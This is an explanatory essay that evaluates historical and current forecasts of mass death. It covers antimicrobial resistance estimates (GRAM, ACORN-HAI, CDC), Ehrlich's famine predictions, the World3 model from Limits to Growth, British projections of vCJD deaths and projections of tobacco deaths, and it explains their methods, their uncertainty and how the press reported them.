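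GRAM's lower forecast of 1.91 million deaths is evidence that KPMG's severe scenario is unlikely, but it does not refute the scenario, because deaths could far exceed that number if KPMG's assumptions came true.

### Weak points in the new estimate

GRAM's first study found the highest death rate in western sub-Saharan Africa, at 27.3 attributable deaths per 100,000 people, but this region also has the least data. For the years since 2010, the second study's models of sepsis and infection types used records of only 409 deaths from the region, all from two of its 19 countries, compared with 28.5 million from high-income North America. The researchers applied the resulting patterns to broader estimates of causes of death, which were also based on little data for western sub-Saharan Africa, with about 29,000 recorded deaths over the same period.

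The trends behind the forecast are uncertain too. Few countries monitored resistance before 2000, so the early part of each trend comes largely from models. The forecast then extends these partly modelled trends for another three decades.

The uncertainty intervals are probably too narrow. When GRAM re-estimated deaths for 2019, the estimate fell slightly, from 1.27 million to 1.20 million, but the interval shrank by more than 60%, to between 1.05 and 1.35 million. More data may justify some of this narrowing. Yet in percentage terms, the interval for 2050 is also narrower than the one GRAM first gave for 2019, a year that had already passed. The researchers acknowledge that the forecast leaves out the emergence of new resistant bacteria, so its interval does not cover one of the main things people fear.

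An earlier check will be possible in 2030, when GRAM expects 1.28 million attributable deaths, 13% more than in 2022. WHO found that resistance increased between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacteria and antibiotic it monitored, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Drug-resistant bacteria pose growing global threat*. Deaths may not rise in proportion to resistance, because better prevention and care offset much of its effect in the past. The 2030 death count will also be an estimate, and it could repeat the same errors if GRAM uses the same methods.

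### What ACORN-HAI found in Asian hospitals

Researchers have since directly challenged one of GRAM's assumptions. Because data were scarce, the GRAM team assumed that resistance raises the risk of death by the same proportion in every country and at every age. ACORN-HAI, a study led by Yin Mo at the National University of Singapore, instead followed individual patients in 41 hospitals across 19 Asian countries. *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* published the results in 2026.

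Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 9,496 patients who had caught a bloodstream infection in hospital or developed pneumonia on a ventilator. Nearly three quarters of the infections were resistant. Within 28 days, 37.7% of patients with resistant infections had died, compared with 30.0% of those with treatable ones.

Patients with resistant infections may have been sicker to begin with, so the researchers compared them with patients who had treatable infections from the same type of organism, and adjusted for age, sex, national income, underlying illness, severity and intensive care. They concluded that resistance accounted for 19.8% of deaths, compared with 10.5% derived from earlier modelling. According to AMR.Solutions (2026), a newsletter by the physician John Rex, that modelling was GRAM's first study.

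The raw death rates give a similar result. If resistance explained the whole difference between 30.0% and 37.7%, it would account for about 16% of all deaths in the study, or 20% of deaths among patients with resistant infections. But the study was observational, so some of the difference could come from illnesses or treatments that the adjustment did not capture.

This evidence does not justify doubling GRAM's global total, because ACORN-HAI covered two severe kinds of hospital infection, while GRAM also counts tuberculosis, typhoid and pneumonia caught outside hospital. GRAM's first study did not separate hospital-acquired bloodstream infections from others, so part of the gap may come from comparing different groups of patients.

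The hospitals were not a random sample either. The Singapore Clinical Research Institute's project page, *ACORN'HAI*, lists preparing for future trials and finding suitable sites among the registry's aims. Hospitals that can take part in trials probably have better laboratories than most, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the result. Infections caught outside hospital need their own studies. *Mortality and Length of Stay* examined bloodstream infections of this kind at sites in nine African and Asian countries. It included a control group of patients whose blood cultures grew nothing, which helps to estimate associated deaths because the group stands in for patients without the infection.

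The differences between countries may matter more than the doubling. Resistance raised the risk of death most in lower-middle-income countries and made little or no difference in hospitals in high-income countries, perhaps because those hospitals had other drugs. If this pattern holds elsewhere, GRAM's single worldwide value is too low for places like Bangladesh and too high for places like Japan. Correcting this would probably increase the global total, because most deaths from infection occur in poorer countries, but ACORN-HAI cannot show by how much.

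### The American recount

The United States has far better records than most countries, but its estimates have also changed a great deal. In October 2026, CDC estimated 9.7 million infections and 50,800 deaths a year, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026). Those totals include *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that is not usually resistant but often follows antibiotic use. Without it, the totals are 9.3 million infections and 39,000 deaths.

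In its previous report, CDC had estimated more than 2.8 million resistant infections and 35,000 deaths a year (Common Dreams, 2019). Infections therefore appear to have more than tripled while deaths rose by about a tenth. The new count probably includes many milder infections, which would explain why the share of infections ending in death appears to have fallen by two thirds. CDC had changed its data sources and methods for every pathogen except the fungus *Candida auris*, and it warned readers not to compare the reports directly.

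The warning had limited effect. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, presented the difference as a real increase in its headline, *CDC report shows rise in drug-resistant infections, deaths in US*. CDC's own language also suggested an increase. ABC News' *Drug-resistant germs are 'growing threat' to US* (2026) quotes the report as calling resistant germs a "growing threat to Americans". Some of the growth is real, since reported cases of *Candida auris*, the one pathogen for which the method stayed the same, rose by more than 50% between 2022 and 2023. But the change in the national total cannot show how much resistance has grown overall.

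A recount like this can also change global estimates. Repeating the Review's baseline calculation with current populations and 39,000 American deaths instead of 23,000 would raise the worldwide figure, excluding tuberculosis, from about 520,000 to roughly 900,000. Much of that increase could come from the change in the CDC's methods.

### What the new cost estimates count

The economic estimates have also changed. The Center for Global Development estimated that world GDP in 2050 would be $1.67 trillion lower if resistance accelerated. This is lost output in a single year, so it isn't comparable to the Review's cumulative $100 trillion. The closest earlier figure is the loss of about $8 trillion in 2050 under KPMG's scenario C, roughly five times as large. Both figures assume that resistance worsens faster, and neither is a forecast of the most likely outcome.

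In October 2026, the physicians Hardik Desai and Digantkumar Patel presented a very different kind of estimate, a loss of $3.5 trillion from drug-resistant infections in 2021 alone. CIDRAP's *Drug-resistant infections linked to $3.5 trillion in global economic losses in 2021* explains that they put a monetary value on healthy years of life lost to illness, disability and early death. Desai called the result "a measure of human loss expressed in money", rather than simply a cash loss to the economy. For example, a retired person's death may barely affect GDP but still counts as a loss in this estimate.

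The headline figure of $3.5 trillion also uses the broader counterfactual. Desai and Patel based it on the 177.7 million healthy years lost in association with resistant infections, of which 42.6 million were directly attributable to resistance. They valued the attributable years at $835 billion. Both figures work out to an average of a little under $20,000 per lost year. Even on the study's own assumptions, making every resistant infection treatable would therefore save at most $835 billion of the $3.5 trillion.

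The size of the estimate also depends on the kind of dollar used. The study equates $3.5 trillion with 2.25% of world GDP, which implies a world economy of about $156 trillion. At market exchange rates, the total for 2021 was nearer $100 trillion, so the study presumably used dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Adjusted dollars are useful for comparing living standards, but they are not amounts a government could collect or spend.

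### How the old number survives

The 10 million figure is still cited alongside the estimates meant to replace it. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, from June 2026, gives GRAM's totals for 2021 and in the next sentence projects 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Later in the same paragraph, it cites GRAM's forecast that deaths will rise by 69.6% from 2022 to 2050, without mentioning that the two projections conflict. A 69.6% increase would bring GRAM's 1.14 million attributable deaths in 2021 to about 1.9 million. To reach 10 million, attributable deaths would have to increase nearly ninefold, and even the 4.71 million associated deaths would have to more than double.

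The introduction to GRAM's forecast paper also carelessly presents the Review's projection as 10 million deaths that "could occur by 2050", omitting "a year". A reader could take this as a cumulative total and conclude that GRAM's forecast of 39.1 million deaths between 2025 and 2050 is almost four times as high.

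## Forecasts of mass famine and collapse from 1968 and 1972

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, compared population growth with food supplies and wrongly forecast vast famines within a decade. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used a computer model to project the world economy to 2100. The collapse it describes lies mostly in the decades after 2000, so it is too early to call the book a failed prophecy, although both bestsellers are still often cited as examples of one.

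### Ehrlich's calculation

Ehrlich writes in his prologue that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever crash programmes governments might start. He makes this forecast without a range or a condition. A revised edition extended the period to include the 1980s.

Ehrlich's baseline was at least 3.5 million starvation deaths a year, a figure he took from a campaign group, the Population Crisis Committee. World population was doubling every 37 years, and food production in poor countries had lagged behind population growth since about 1958. In 1966, after bad harvests, food per person worldwide fell 2% from the year before. But the book gives no method for estimating deaths from a food shortage. Even 200 million deaths in a decade would be 20 million a year, nearly six times the baseline, and Ehrlich never derived that increase.

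In the prologue he presented massive famines as certain, but his chapter on food is more cautious. There he wrote that the scale of the famines was hard to guess. If the optimists were right, existing misery would continue for perhaps two decades, and if the pessimists were right, massive famines would begin by the early 1980s. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists.

### What happened to food, births and deaths

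The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists famines that killed about 100,000 people or more, along with a few smaller ones. The totals below add up its estimates by the decade each famine began, except that the Sahel famine of 1969–74 is counted in the 1970s.

| Decade | Famine deaths |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 3.3 million |
| 1980s | 1.6 million |
| 1990s | 1.2 million |
| 2000s | 0.3 million |
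| 2010s | 1.3 million |
| 2020–24 | 1.0 million |

Famine deaths are hard to count, but the 1970s total would have to be about sixty times too low for the forecast to be right. The causes were also mostly different from those forecast. Bangladesh and Cambodia account for four fifths of the decade's famine deaths. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) describes research which found that food available per person in Bangladesh had not fallen significantly in 1974. Floods made people expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation pushed prices beyond what the poor could pay. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge government starved its own population.

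India was Ehrlich's main example. He quoted the forecaster Louis Bean, who gave two-to-one odds that the Indian grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. By 1970–71 the harvest was about 108 million tonnes. A severe drought struck the state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, and the government responded with public works that employed up to 5 million people. Our World in Data (2017) reports that one researcher found little or no rise in mortality, while two others estimated 130,000 extra deaths, which is still far fewer than Ehrlich forecast.

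The population half of his argument proved much more accurate. If the 3.5 billion people of 1968 had doubled in 37 years, the population would have been 7 billion in 2005, and the world reached that number around 2011. The food half proved wrong, as the world's average cereal yield roughly tripled between 1961 and 2020, from about 1.4 to 4.1 tonnes per hectare, while the population grew about two and a half times. Birth rates also fell, from about five children per woman in the late 1960s to about 2.3 in the early 2020s.

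Ehrlich also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. This forecast is easier to test because it does not depend on how one defines starvation. According to an online encyclopedia entry on *The Population Bomb*, the rate fell from 13 deaths per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90.

According to the same entry, Ehrlich suggested in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That total covers four decades instead of one and evidently includes chronic hunger as well as famine. It averages roughly 5 to 7 million deaths a year, up to twice his own baseline, which is a terrible toll but not the sudden increase he had forecast.

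### Whether the warning prevented the famines

Ehrlich later argued that warnings like his had helped prevent the famines. This defence is difficult to make because he had predicted in the prologue that crash programmes would fail. If such programmes did prevent the famines, his forecast was wrong about their effect.

The timing also counts against Ehrlich, because the Green Revolution was under way before the first printing of *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. High-yielding wheat and rice were spreading, along with greater use of fertilizer and irrigation. India imported about 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966. In spring 1968 it harvested roughly 16.5 million tonnes of wheat, about a third more than its previous record, helped by good weather. Ehrlich mentioned the new varieties as a hopeful sign but thought it too early to judge their potential.

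Earlier warnings may well have contributed, since fear of famine in Asia was one reason foundations and governments had paid for plant breeding. Ehrlich's book could have influenced only what came later, such as family planning. Yet The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that he attributed falling birth rates to women's education and jobs, access to contraception and the cost of large families. A campaign could have helped with some of these, but nobody has isolated the book's effect.

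At 85, Ehrlich made a more modest and more believable claim when he told Smithsonian Magazine that the book had made population control "acceptable" as a subject for debate. But its influence was not all good, and anyone who credits the warning with benefits has to count the harms too. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that the book's emphasis on population also influenced oppressive policies. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, points to Ehrlich's support for coercive sterilisation in India.

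### How World3 produces a collapse

The Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team's model, World3, has five main variables: population, food production, industrial production, non-renewable resources and pollution.

The model consists of stocks, flows and feedback. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as people or factories. Flows change a stock, as when births add people and deaths remove them. Feedback occurs when the size of a stock affects its own flows. More people have more children, which speeds up growth. But more people also leave less food for each person, which eventually raises the death rate and slows growth.

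If the slowing effects worked immediately, population and industry could level off near their limits. Delays make them overshoot. Suppose pollution grows by 3% a year and takes 20 years to damage crops. By the time the damage from reaching a safe limit appears, pollution is already about 1.8 times that limit (1.03^20), and the damage from those 20 years of growth is still to come. Population also responds slowly, because a country with many children will have many parents a generation later. Overshoot turns into collapse when it also destroys what supports the economy, for example by eroding farmland or using up ores.

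The best-known simulation is the "standard run", which assumes no major change in the physical, economic and social relationships that governed growth until 1970. It starts with enough resources for 250 years at 1970 rates of use. As mines become poorer, industry spends more of its capital on extracting resources and has less left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output then falls, and so do the supplies of fertilizer, machinery and medical services that depend on it. Population keeps growing for some time before deaths exceed births. Resilience (2022), a website on sustainability, summarises the result as major disruption starting in the first half of the 21st century.

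World3's results also conflict with Ehrlich's claim that population control was "the only answer". In one simulation, Meadows and colleagues held population constant from 1975 and left everything else as in the standard run. Industrial growth continued until resources ran short, followed by what *The Limits to Growth* calls "a sudden collapse of the industrial system".

### Scenarios and misattributed dates

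*The Limits to Growth* (1972) called its results predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". Its graphs were meant to show patterns of behaviour, such as overshoot, rather than values for particular years. The book still made a conditional forecast, though a vague one. Its first conclusion was that if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden, uncontrollable decline.

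Critics have often accused *The Limits to Growth* of predicting that gold would run out by 1981 and oil by 1992. These dates come from a table, separate from the World3 model, that shows how long each resource would last under several assumptions. The dates assume that use grows exponentially and that nobody finds more, in which case gold would last nine years and oil 20. If reserves were five times as large, oil would last 50 years.

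*The Limits to Growth* (1972) uses chromium to explain the purpose of its resource calculations. Known reserves would last about 400 years at constant use, but only 95 if use kept growing exponentially. A more realistic calculation, in which rising prices reduce demand, gives 125 years, and doubling the reserves extends this only to 145. The book concluded that most important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially. That claim cannot be settled before about 2070.

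*The Limits to Growth* does contain some forecasts for specific years, although World3 did not produce them. The book gave a world population of 7 billion by 2000, but the actual number was about 6.1 billion. Its figure for carbon dioxide that year was 380 parts per million, compared with a measured concentration of about 370. It also repeated a projection that American nuclear capacity would exceed 900,000 megawatts by 2000. Actual capacity was a little under 100,000 megawatts.

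### What critics changed

William Nordhaus's 1973 paper *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* criticized World2, an earlier and simpler model by Jay Forrester, whose methods the World3 team had adopted. Nordhaus, an economist, objected that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from data and had left out technological progress and the replacement of scarce materials by plentiful ones. When Nordhaus changed the assumptions about technology, substitution or population, the model behaved very differently and could avoid collapse. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had taken single equations out of context, because the birth rate in the model depends on several conditions at once. Their reply answered part of the objection about population, but the model still lacked continuing technological progress.

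A group at the University of Sussex examined World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973). They found that the collapse could be postponed or avoided if technology improved resource supply, food production and pollution control by a small percentage every year. One of them, Christopher Freeman, summed up the objection as "Malthus in, Malthus out", after the economist who had argued that population tends to outgrow food.

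The MIT team had also tested technology, but mostly one improvement at a time. When they doubled the resources in their model, pollution caused the collapse instead, and when they added pollution controls, food ran short. They argued that solving one problem lets growth continue until it reaches the next one.

A calculation simpler than the World3 model shows why the two sides got such different answers. It starts with a resource that would last 250 years at present use, in an economy growing by 4% a year.

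| Assumption | Years until the resource runs out |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 60 |
| Reserves double once | 76 |
| Resource needed per unit of output falls 2% a year | 90 |
| It falls 4% a year | 250 |
| It falls 5% a year | Never |

In the last row, total use shrinks by about 1% a year, so all future consumption adds up to only about 100 years' worth at today's rate. Exponential growth always overtakes a single improvement in efficiency, but continuing improvement can offset it if it is fast enough. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether efficiency can keep improving faster than the economy grows, for every limit at once and without long delays. The critics established that collapse depended on an assumption about this, but in 1973 neither side could show from data that its own assumption was right.

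### Comparisons with later data

In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national research agency CSIRO, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three scenarios from *The Limits to Growth*: the standard run, one with extensive new technology, and one with deliberate stabilisation. In a passage that Resilience quotes, he reported that the data "most closely match" the standard run for almost all the variables.

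In *The Limits to Growth model*, Gaya Herrington (2022) describes a later test of four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. In the results, published in 2021, the standard run was no longer among the two best matches. Those were "business as usual 2", which assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and "comprehensive technology", which has declines but no collapse. The data fitted these two very different futures about equally well, and Herrington noted that the scenarios diverge much more after 2020.

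In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit the historical data better. The recalibrated model still produced overshoot and collapse, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later. They kept the model's structure and chose the parameters to fit the data, so the result is not an independent confirmation. If a peak keeps moving later as new data arrive, the model may have the timing slightly wrong, or the peak may never occur.

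All three comparisons mainly test the years of growth, when the output depends mostly on the feedback that makes population and capital grow. The collapse depends on other parts of the model, such as how quickly extraction becomes expensive and how strongly pollution reduces harvests. These parts have little effect until a limit is near, so a model that gets them badly wrong can still fit the earlier data. The standard run also needs a figure for the total stock of usable resources, which nobody can measure because it changes with prices and technology.

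Suppose someone gives a collapse this century a 20% chance. They think the data up to 2020 had a 90% chance of fitting World3 if a collapse is coming, and an 80% chance if growth will level off gently. Learning that the data do fit should raise their estimate only to 22%, because the fit was almost as likely without a collapse as with one.

Researchers could get better evidence by testing the parts of the model that cause the collapse. In the standard run, the share of industrial capital used to obtain resources rises markedly before output falls. In "business as usual 2", pollution begins to reduce food production and life expectancy. Researchers can measure these effects directly without waiting for the world economy to decline.

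## Projected deaths from variant CJD in Britain

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught mainly by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Both diseases are caused by prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. This happens so slowly that symptoms appear only years after infection. In August 2000, researchers at Oxford estimated that Britain would eventually have between 63 and 136,000 cases. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), from Britain's CJD surveillance unit (NCJDRSU), lists 178 vCJD deaths and no known patient still alive.

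In March 1996, when the government announced a possible link between BSE and the new disease, doctors had identified only ten patients. But millions of people had eaten British beef, and Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002), in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD*, estimated that about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the food supply since 1980. The ten patients could have been a large part of the epidemic or only its beginning. Collinge (1999), in *Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, argued that the early patients might have caught the disease before the cattle epidemic became visible. If so, the heavier exposure that came later could cause many more cases over decades.

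### Working backwards from deaths

Epidemiologists approached the problem with back-calculation, a method first developed for AIDS. Deaths in any year come from infections in many earlier years, each weighted by the chance that the disease takes that long:

deaths in year u = sum over earlier years t of I(t) × f(u − t)

Here I(t) is the number of people infected in year t, and f is the chance of an incubation period of a given length. Suppose 1,000 people caught the disease in 1985 and 2,000 in 1989. If 1% of infections kill after 11 years and 0.5% after seven, there will be 10 + 10 = 20 deaths in 1996.

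Researchers can work out the number of infections, the incubation period or the number of cases if they know the other two. For cattle, they had case counts and a rough incubation period from feeding experiments, so they could estimate infections. They found that only about one infected animal in five ever became a confirmed case, because farmers slaughtered most cattle at about two years old and the disease took five years to appear.

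The only human data the researchers had were deaths from variant CJD. They assumed that human infections rose and fell with the number of infected cattle eaten, which gave the timing of the infections but not their number. That number depended on how infectious the beef was, which nobody knew. Nobody knew the incubation period either.

A simplified calculation shows how little ten cases could reveal about the eventual number of deaths. It assumes that all infections occurred in 1989, around the peak of exposure, and that ten people had fallen ill by 1996. It also assumes that incubation periods are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale in every row, and that nobody infected dies of anything else.

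| Median incubation | Share ill within 7 years | Infections needed for ten cases | Further cases in the next 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 50% | 20 | 8 |
| 15 years | 6.4% | 160 | 60 |
| 30 years | 0.18% | 5,500 | 340 |
| 60 years | 0.0009% | 1.2 million | 2,100 |

All four rows fit the ten cases equally well, although the number of infections differs by a factor of about 60,000. Their projected deaths for 1997 to 2003 also differ. Britain had 126 deaths from vCJD in those years, which is between the figures in the second and third rows.

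Real projections also have to allow for deaths from other causes. With a median incubation period of 60 years, most of the 1.2 million infected people would die of something else first.

### The successive projections

In January 1997, Simon Cousens of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and his colleagues published a projection in *Nature* based on 14 cases. According to BioWorld Today, the possible totals ranged from hundreds of cases to many thousands, with one scenario of about 1,600. Cousens thought the small number of cases so far had ruled out the most catastrophic outcomes. A rival group under Roy Anderson at Oxford, using data to the end of 1997, did not rule them out. Its scenarios ranged from very few cases to over a million by 2040.

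In its next analysis, in August 2000, the Oxford group tried more than five million combinations of assumptions and kept those that fitted the deaths up to the end of 1999. HUM-MOLGEN's *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (2000), which reprints *Nature*'s press release, gives the resulting range as 63 to 136,000 cases among the 40% of the population with a genetic type known to be susceptible. It adds that there would be more than 6,000 cases only if the average incubation period was about as long as a human life.

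In *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic* (2001), d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith of the London group reached a much lower maximum. They found that the data fitted anything from a few hundred infections to several million. But if millions were infected, the average incubation period had to be well beyond the human lifespan, so at most several thousand people would live long enough to develop the disease.

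Another model from that year assumed that incubation took about 17 years and that children under 15 were the most susceptible. According to innovations-report's *BSE's epidemic proportions*, its forecast was far less uncertain, at about 205 cases in total with a 95% chance of no more than 403. Cousens said he was surprised that anyone could be so certain.

In January 2002, Anderson's group, by then at Imperial College London, studied the risk from BSE in sheep. Farmers had given sheep some of the same feed as cattle, although nobody had found BSE in the national flock. FWi's *CJD from sheep could kill thousands* reported a range of 110 to 150,000 deaths if sheep were infected. Neil Ferguson, who led the study, said the team had used pessimistic assumptions and had not tried to estimate how likely such an infection was. The result was therefore a scenario whose upper end depended on an infection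 that might never have happened.

### Why the upper limit fell

The limits for beef alone fell quickly as researchers added each year's deaths to the data. In April 2003, *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, by Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, gave a best estimate of 40 further deaths, with a 95% interval of 9 to 540.

| Data to the end of | Deaths in that year | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
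| 1997 | 10 | Over 1 million |
| 1999 | 15 | 136,000 |
| 2000 | 28 | About 50,000 |
| 2001 | 20 | About 7,000 |
| 2002 | 17 | 540 |

The first two limits are the largest epidemics that fitted the data, and the last three are the upper ends of 95% intervals for future cases. This difference is small compared with the fall in the limits from over a million to 540.

Between 1997 and 1999, two observations ruled out the largest projected epidemics. Deaths were rising much more slowly than they would have at the start of a huge epidemic. The patients also stayed young, with a median age at death of about 29. If young people had merely fallen ill sooner than older people, the average age should have risen as older people fell ill too. It didn't, which suggested that young people were more susceptible or had eaten riskier food, and that fewer people were at high risk than the models had allowed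 for.

The trend was hard to read from year to year. In January 2000 the Oxford group said the maximum toll would be 14,000 if cases held steady for another year, according to FWi's *CJD toll likely to be lower* (2000). Instead, deaths nearly doubled. That July, Walgate's *Human mad cow disease rising* reported that the government's advisers saw cases growing by 20–30% a year. The epidemic was then peaking, but extending that growth for a few decades would have predicted a catastrophe.

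The decline in deaths in 2001 and 2002 was much more informative than the earlier rise. While deaths are still increasing, a short incubation period with few infections can produce the same pattern as a long one with many. Once deaths peak, the gap between peak exposure and peak deaths gives a rough idea of the incubation period. For vCJD that gap was about 11 years, and Ghani's team could then estimate an average incubation period of 12.6 years, though with a wide 95% interval of 8 to 35 years. The team attributed the fall in the upper limit on projected deaths, from 50,000 to 540, entirely to the drop in deaths and the unchanging ages of the patients.

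### Reports of the upper end

News reports often gave the upper limit without the rest of the range. When the London group published its lower estimate, Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* reported that rival researchers had "estimated the death toll closer to 136,000", which was the highest figure in their range. Hyland (2000), *British government warns variant CJD deaths may rise to 250,000*, called the government's still higher figure a "worst case scenario" in the article but not in the headline.

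The Daily Express headline on the sheep study, quoted in FWi's *Papers predict CJD deaths from lamb*, was "BSE could kill 150,000 of us". It left out both the lower limit of the estimate and the condition the estimate depended on, though the article below it acknowledged that the study was theoretical. The Guardian printed a range from 20 to 150,000 and described the estimates as varying "wildly".

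In 2000 the researchers gave no probabilities within their range, so a reader who saw only "63 to 136,000" might reasonably have taken the middle, about 68,000, as the most likely result. The press release showed that any total above 6,000 required an extreme assumption about the incubation period, but that condition was harder to fit into a headline than the number.

### Whether the forecasts failed

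The 2000 range contained the outcome, but its upper limit was more than 2,000 times its lower limit, so a miss would have been surprising. The lower limit was also out of date when published, because the model used deaths only to the end of 1999 and Britain had counted 76 cases by July 2000. Anderson later told Prospect magazine that "in a normal world we wouldn't have published".

There was still a good case for publishing such a wide range. The government had to make decisions about blood, surgery and food, and the data were consistent with both a small epidemic and a large one. A narrower range would have required assumptions that nobody could defend at the time. The failure was mostly in how people used the range, especially when they treated its upper end as a prediction.

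The 2003 projection is a better test because it was much more specific. Ghani's team expected 20 deaths in 2003–2005 and 40 in 2003–2008, and the actual counts were 32 and 44. The total after 2002 has reached 57, compared with the best estimate of 40. All three counts are well within the 95% intervals. The 57 deaths include at least one patient with a genetic type that the model didn't cover.

The 2001 model predicted 205 cases, which was also fairly close to the 178 recorded. This may have been partly luck, since the model assumed an average incubation period of 17 years and later fits put it closer to 12.

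A later forecast has so far been less accurate than the one from 2003, despite more recent data, because it included groups that the data barely described. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) added people of other genetic types and infection through blood transfusions. Its median was 390 future cases, with a 95% interval of 84 to 3,000. Only seven people have died since 2010. The forecast covers a long period, so it could still prove right, but at least 77 more cases would have to appear to reach the bottom of the interval.

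The epidemic stayed small mainly because BSE rarely passes from cattle to people, not because the projections prompted precautions. There were about 174 cases from food, or roughly one for every 4,300 infected cattle that entered the food supply. The Oxford model had allowed for an average of up to two cases per infected animal. Britain banned the suspect cattle feed in 1988 and began keeping the riskiest tissues out of food in 1989, years before anyone projected human deaths. Most of the exposure that mattered had already happened by 1996. Those earlier controls probably did prevent many infections, but the projections already took them into account.

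Three people developed vCJD from blood transfusions they had received in the late 1990s. Britain began removing white cells from donated blood in 1999, and nobody is known to have caught the disease from a transfusion since.

### Silent carriers and genetic type

Many more people may carry the abnormal protein than have become ill. Researchers tested appendixes that surgeons had removed for other reasons. *Public health risks from subclinical variant CJD* reports that the first of these surveys found the protein in about one in 4,000 people and the second in about one in 2,000. In a population of 60 million, one in 2,000 is 30,000 people, nearly 170 times the number of known deaths.

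By 2003 the first survey had reported a single positive among 8,318 samples. When Ghani's team added this result to their model, the best estimate of future deaths rose from 40 to 100 and the upper limit from 540 to 2,600. The number of deaths since then is closer to the estimate made without the survey.

One explanation is that most carriers die of other causes before the disease develops. Another is that some of the positive results are unrelated to BSE. A third survey, *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices* (Gill, Spencer and colleagues, 2020), looked at appendixes from before and after the main period of exposure and still found seven positives. If the test also detects something harmless or much older than BSE, then one in 2,000 overestimates the rate of vCJD infection.

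Genetic differences make future deaths harder to project. At codon 129, a position in the prion gene, a person can have two copies of variant M (MM), two of variant V (VV), or one of each (MV). About 40% of people of European descent are MM, as were all but one of the tested patients with a definite diagnosis. The exception, an MV patient, died in 2016. Two of the three positive appendixes in the first survey came from people with VV, though no one with that type has yet developed vCJD. In other prion diseases, people with MV have fallen ill more than 40 years after infection, so a second wave of vCJD remains possible.

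*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such a wave is very unlikely. Its main model gives a 48% chance of no further cases and an average of 2.7. A pessimistic version, which assumes high susceptibility and an average incubation period of about 45 years in the other genetic types, predicts 65 cases. It also predicts five or six cases between 2024 and 2026, but surveillance had found none by September 2025.

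The model's forecast may be somewhat too low. When fitted only to data up to 2006, the model predicted about seven MM cases for 2007–2023, but there were 18. When fitted to data up to 2010, it predicted fewer than two later cases, but there were six. These underestimates suggest that long incubation periods are more common than the model assumes. Replacing its lognormal curve with one that allows more very long incubations raises the average forecast from 2.7 to 6.6 cases, which is still far fewer than was first feared.

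Doctors may also have missed some cases. Only examining the brain can confirm vCJD, and the autopsy rate for suspected CJD has fallen from 70–80% two decades ago to below 10%. The MV patient's illness looked more like sporadic CJD, a more common form that does not come from beef. If doctors missed four such patients in the past, the main model's average rises to 4.9 future cases.

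## Projected deaths from tobacco

In the 1990s, the epidemiologists Richard Peto and Alan Lopez and their colleagues projected that tobacco would kill about 10 million people a year by around 2030. That date is now only a few years away, and current estimates are close to 6 million deaths a year among smokers. The toll will probably fall well short of 10 million, but tobacco deaths have been far more predictable than famine deaths or cases of vCJD.

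### The first statements

Peto (1994) wrote in *Smoking and death* that yearly deaths from tobacco would rise over the next 40 years "from about three million to more than 10 million" "if current smoking patterns persist". By this he meant that many young adults would continue to take up smoking and few older smokers would quit. *Background*, a 1998 briefing from Oxford's Clinical Trial Service Unit, gave the better-known version of 10 million deaths a year by about 2030, with 70% of them in developing countries.

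Tobacco is projected to cause about a billion deaths in the twenty-first century, compared with 100 million in the twentieth. The projection appears in *General Remarks*, part of a 2004 volume on smoking from IARC, WHO's cancer research agency. About 150 million of the deaths would come by 2024, 300 million between 2025 and 2049, and more than 500 million after that.

About 100 million people reach adulthood each year, and 30 million of them become smokers. If most keep smoking and half of those die from it, tobacco will eventually kill 10 to 15 million people a year.

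The projection's timing is based on the long delay between smoking and death. In the United States, average consumption rose from one cigarette a day per adult in 1910 to ten in 1950. Tobacco caused 12% of American deaths at ages 35–69 in 1950 and 33% in 1990. Consumption among Chinese men rose by the same amount between 1952 and 1992, about 40 years later, and tobacco caused 12% of their deaths at those ages in 1990. IARC therefore projected 33% for 2030. Data from Hong Kong give some support to this projection. Men's smoking peaked there in the early 1970s, and by 1998 tobacco already caused a third of male deaths in this age group.

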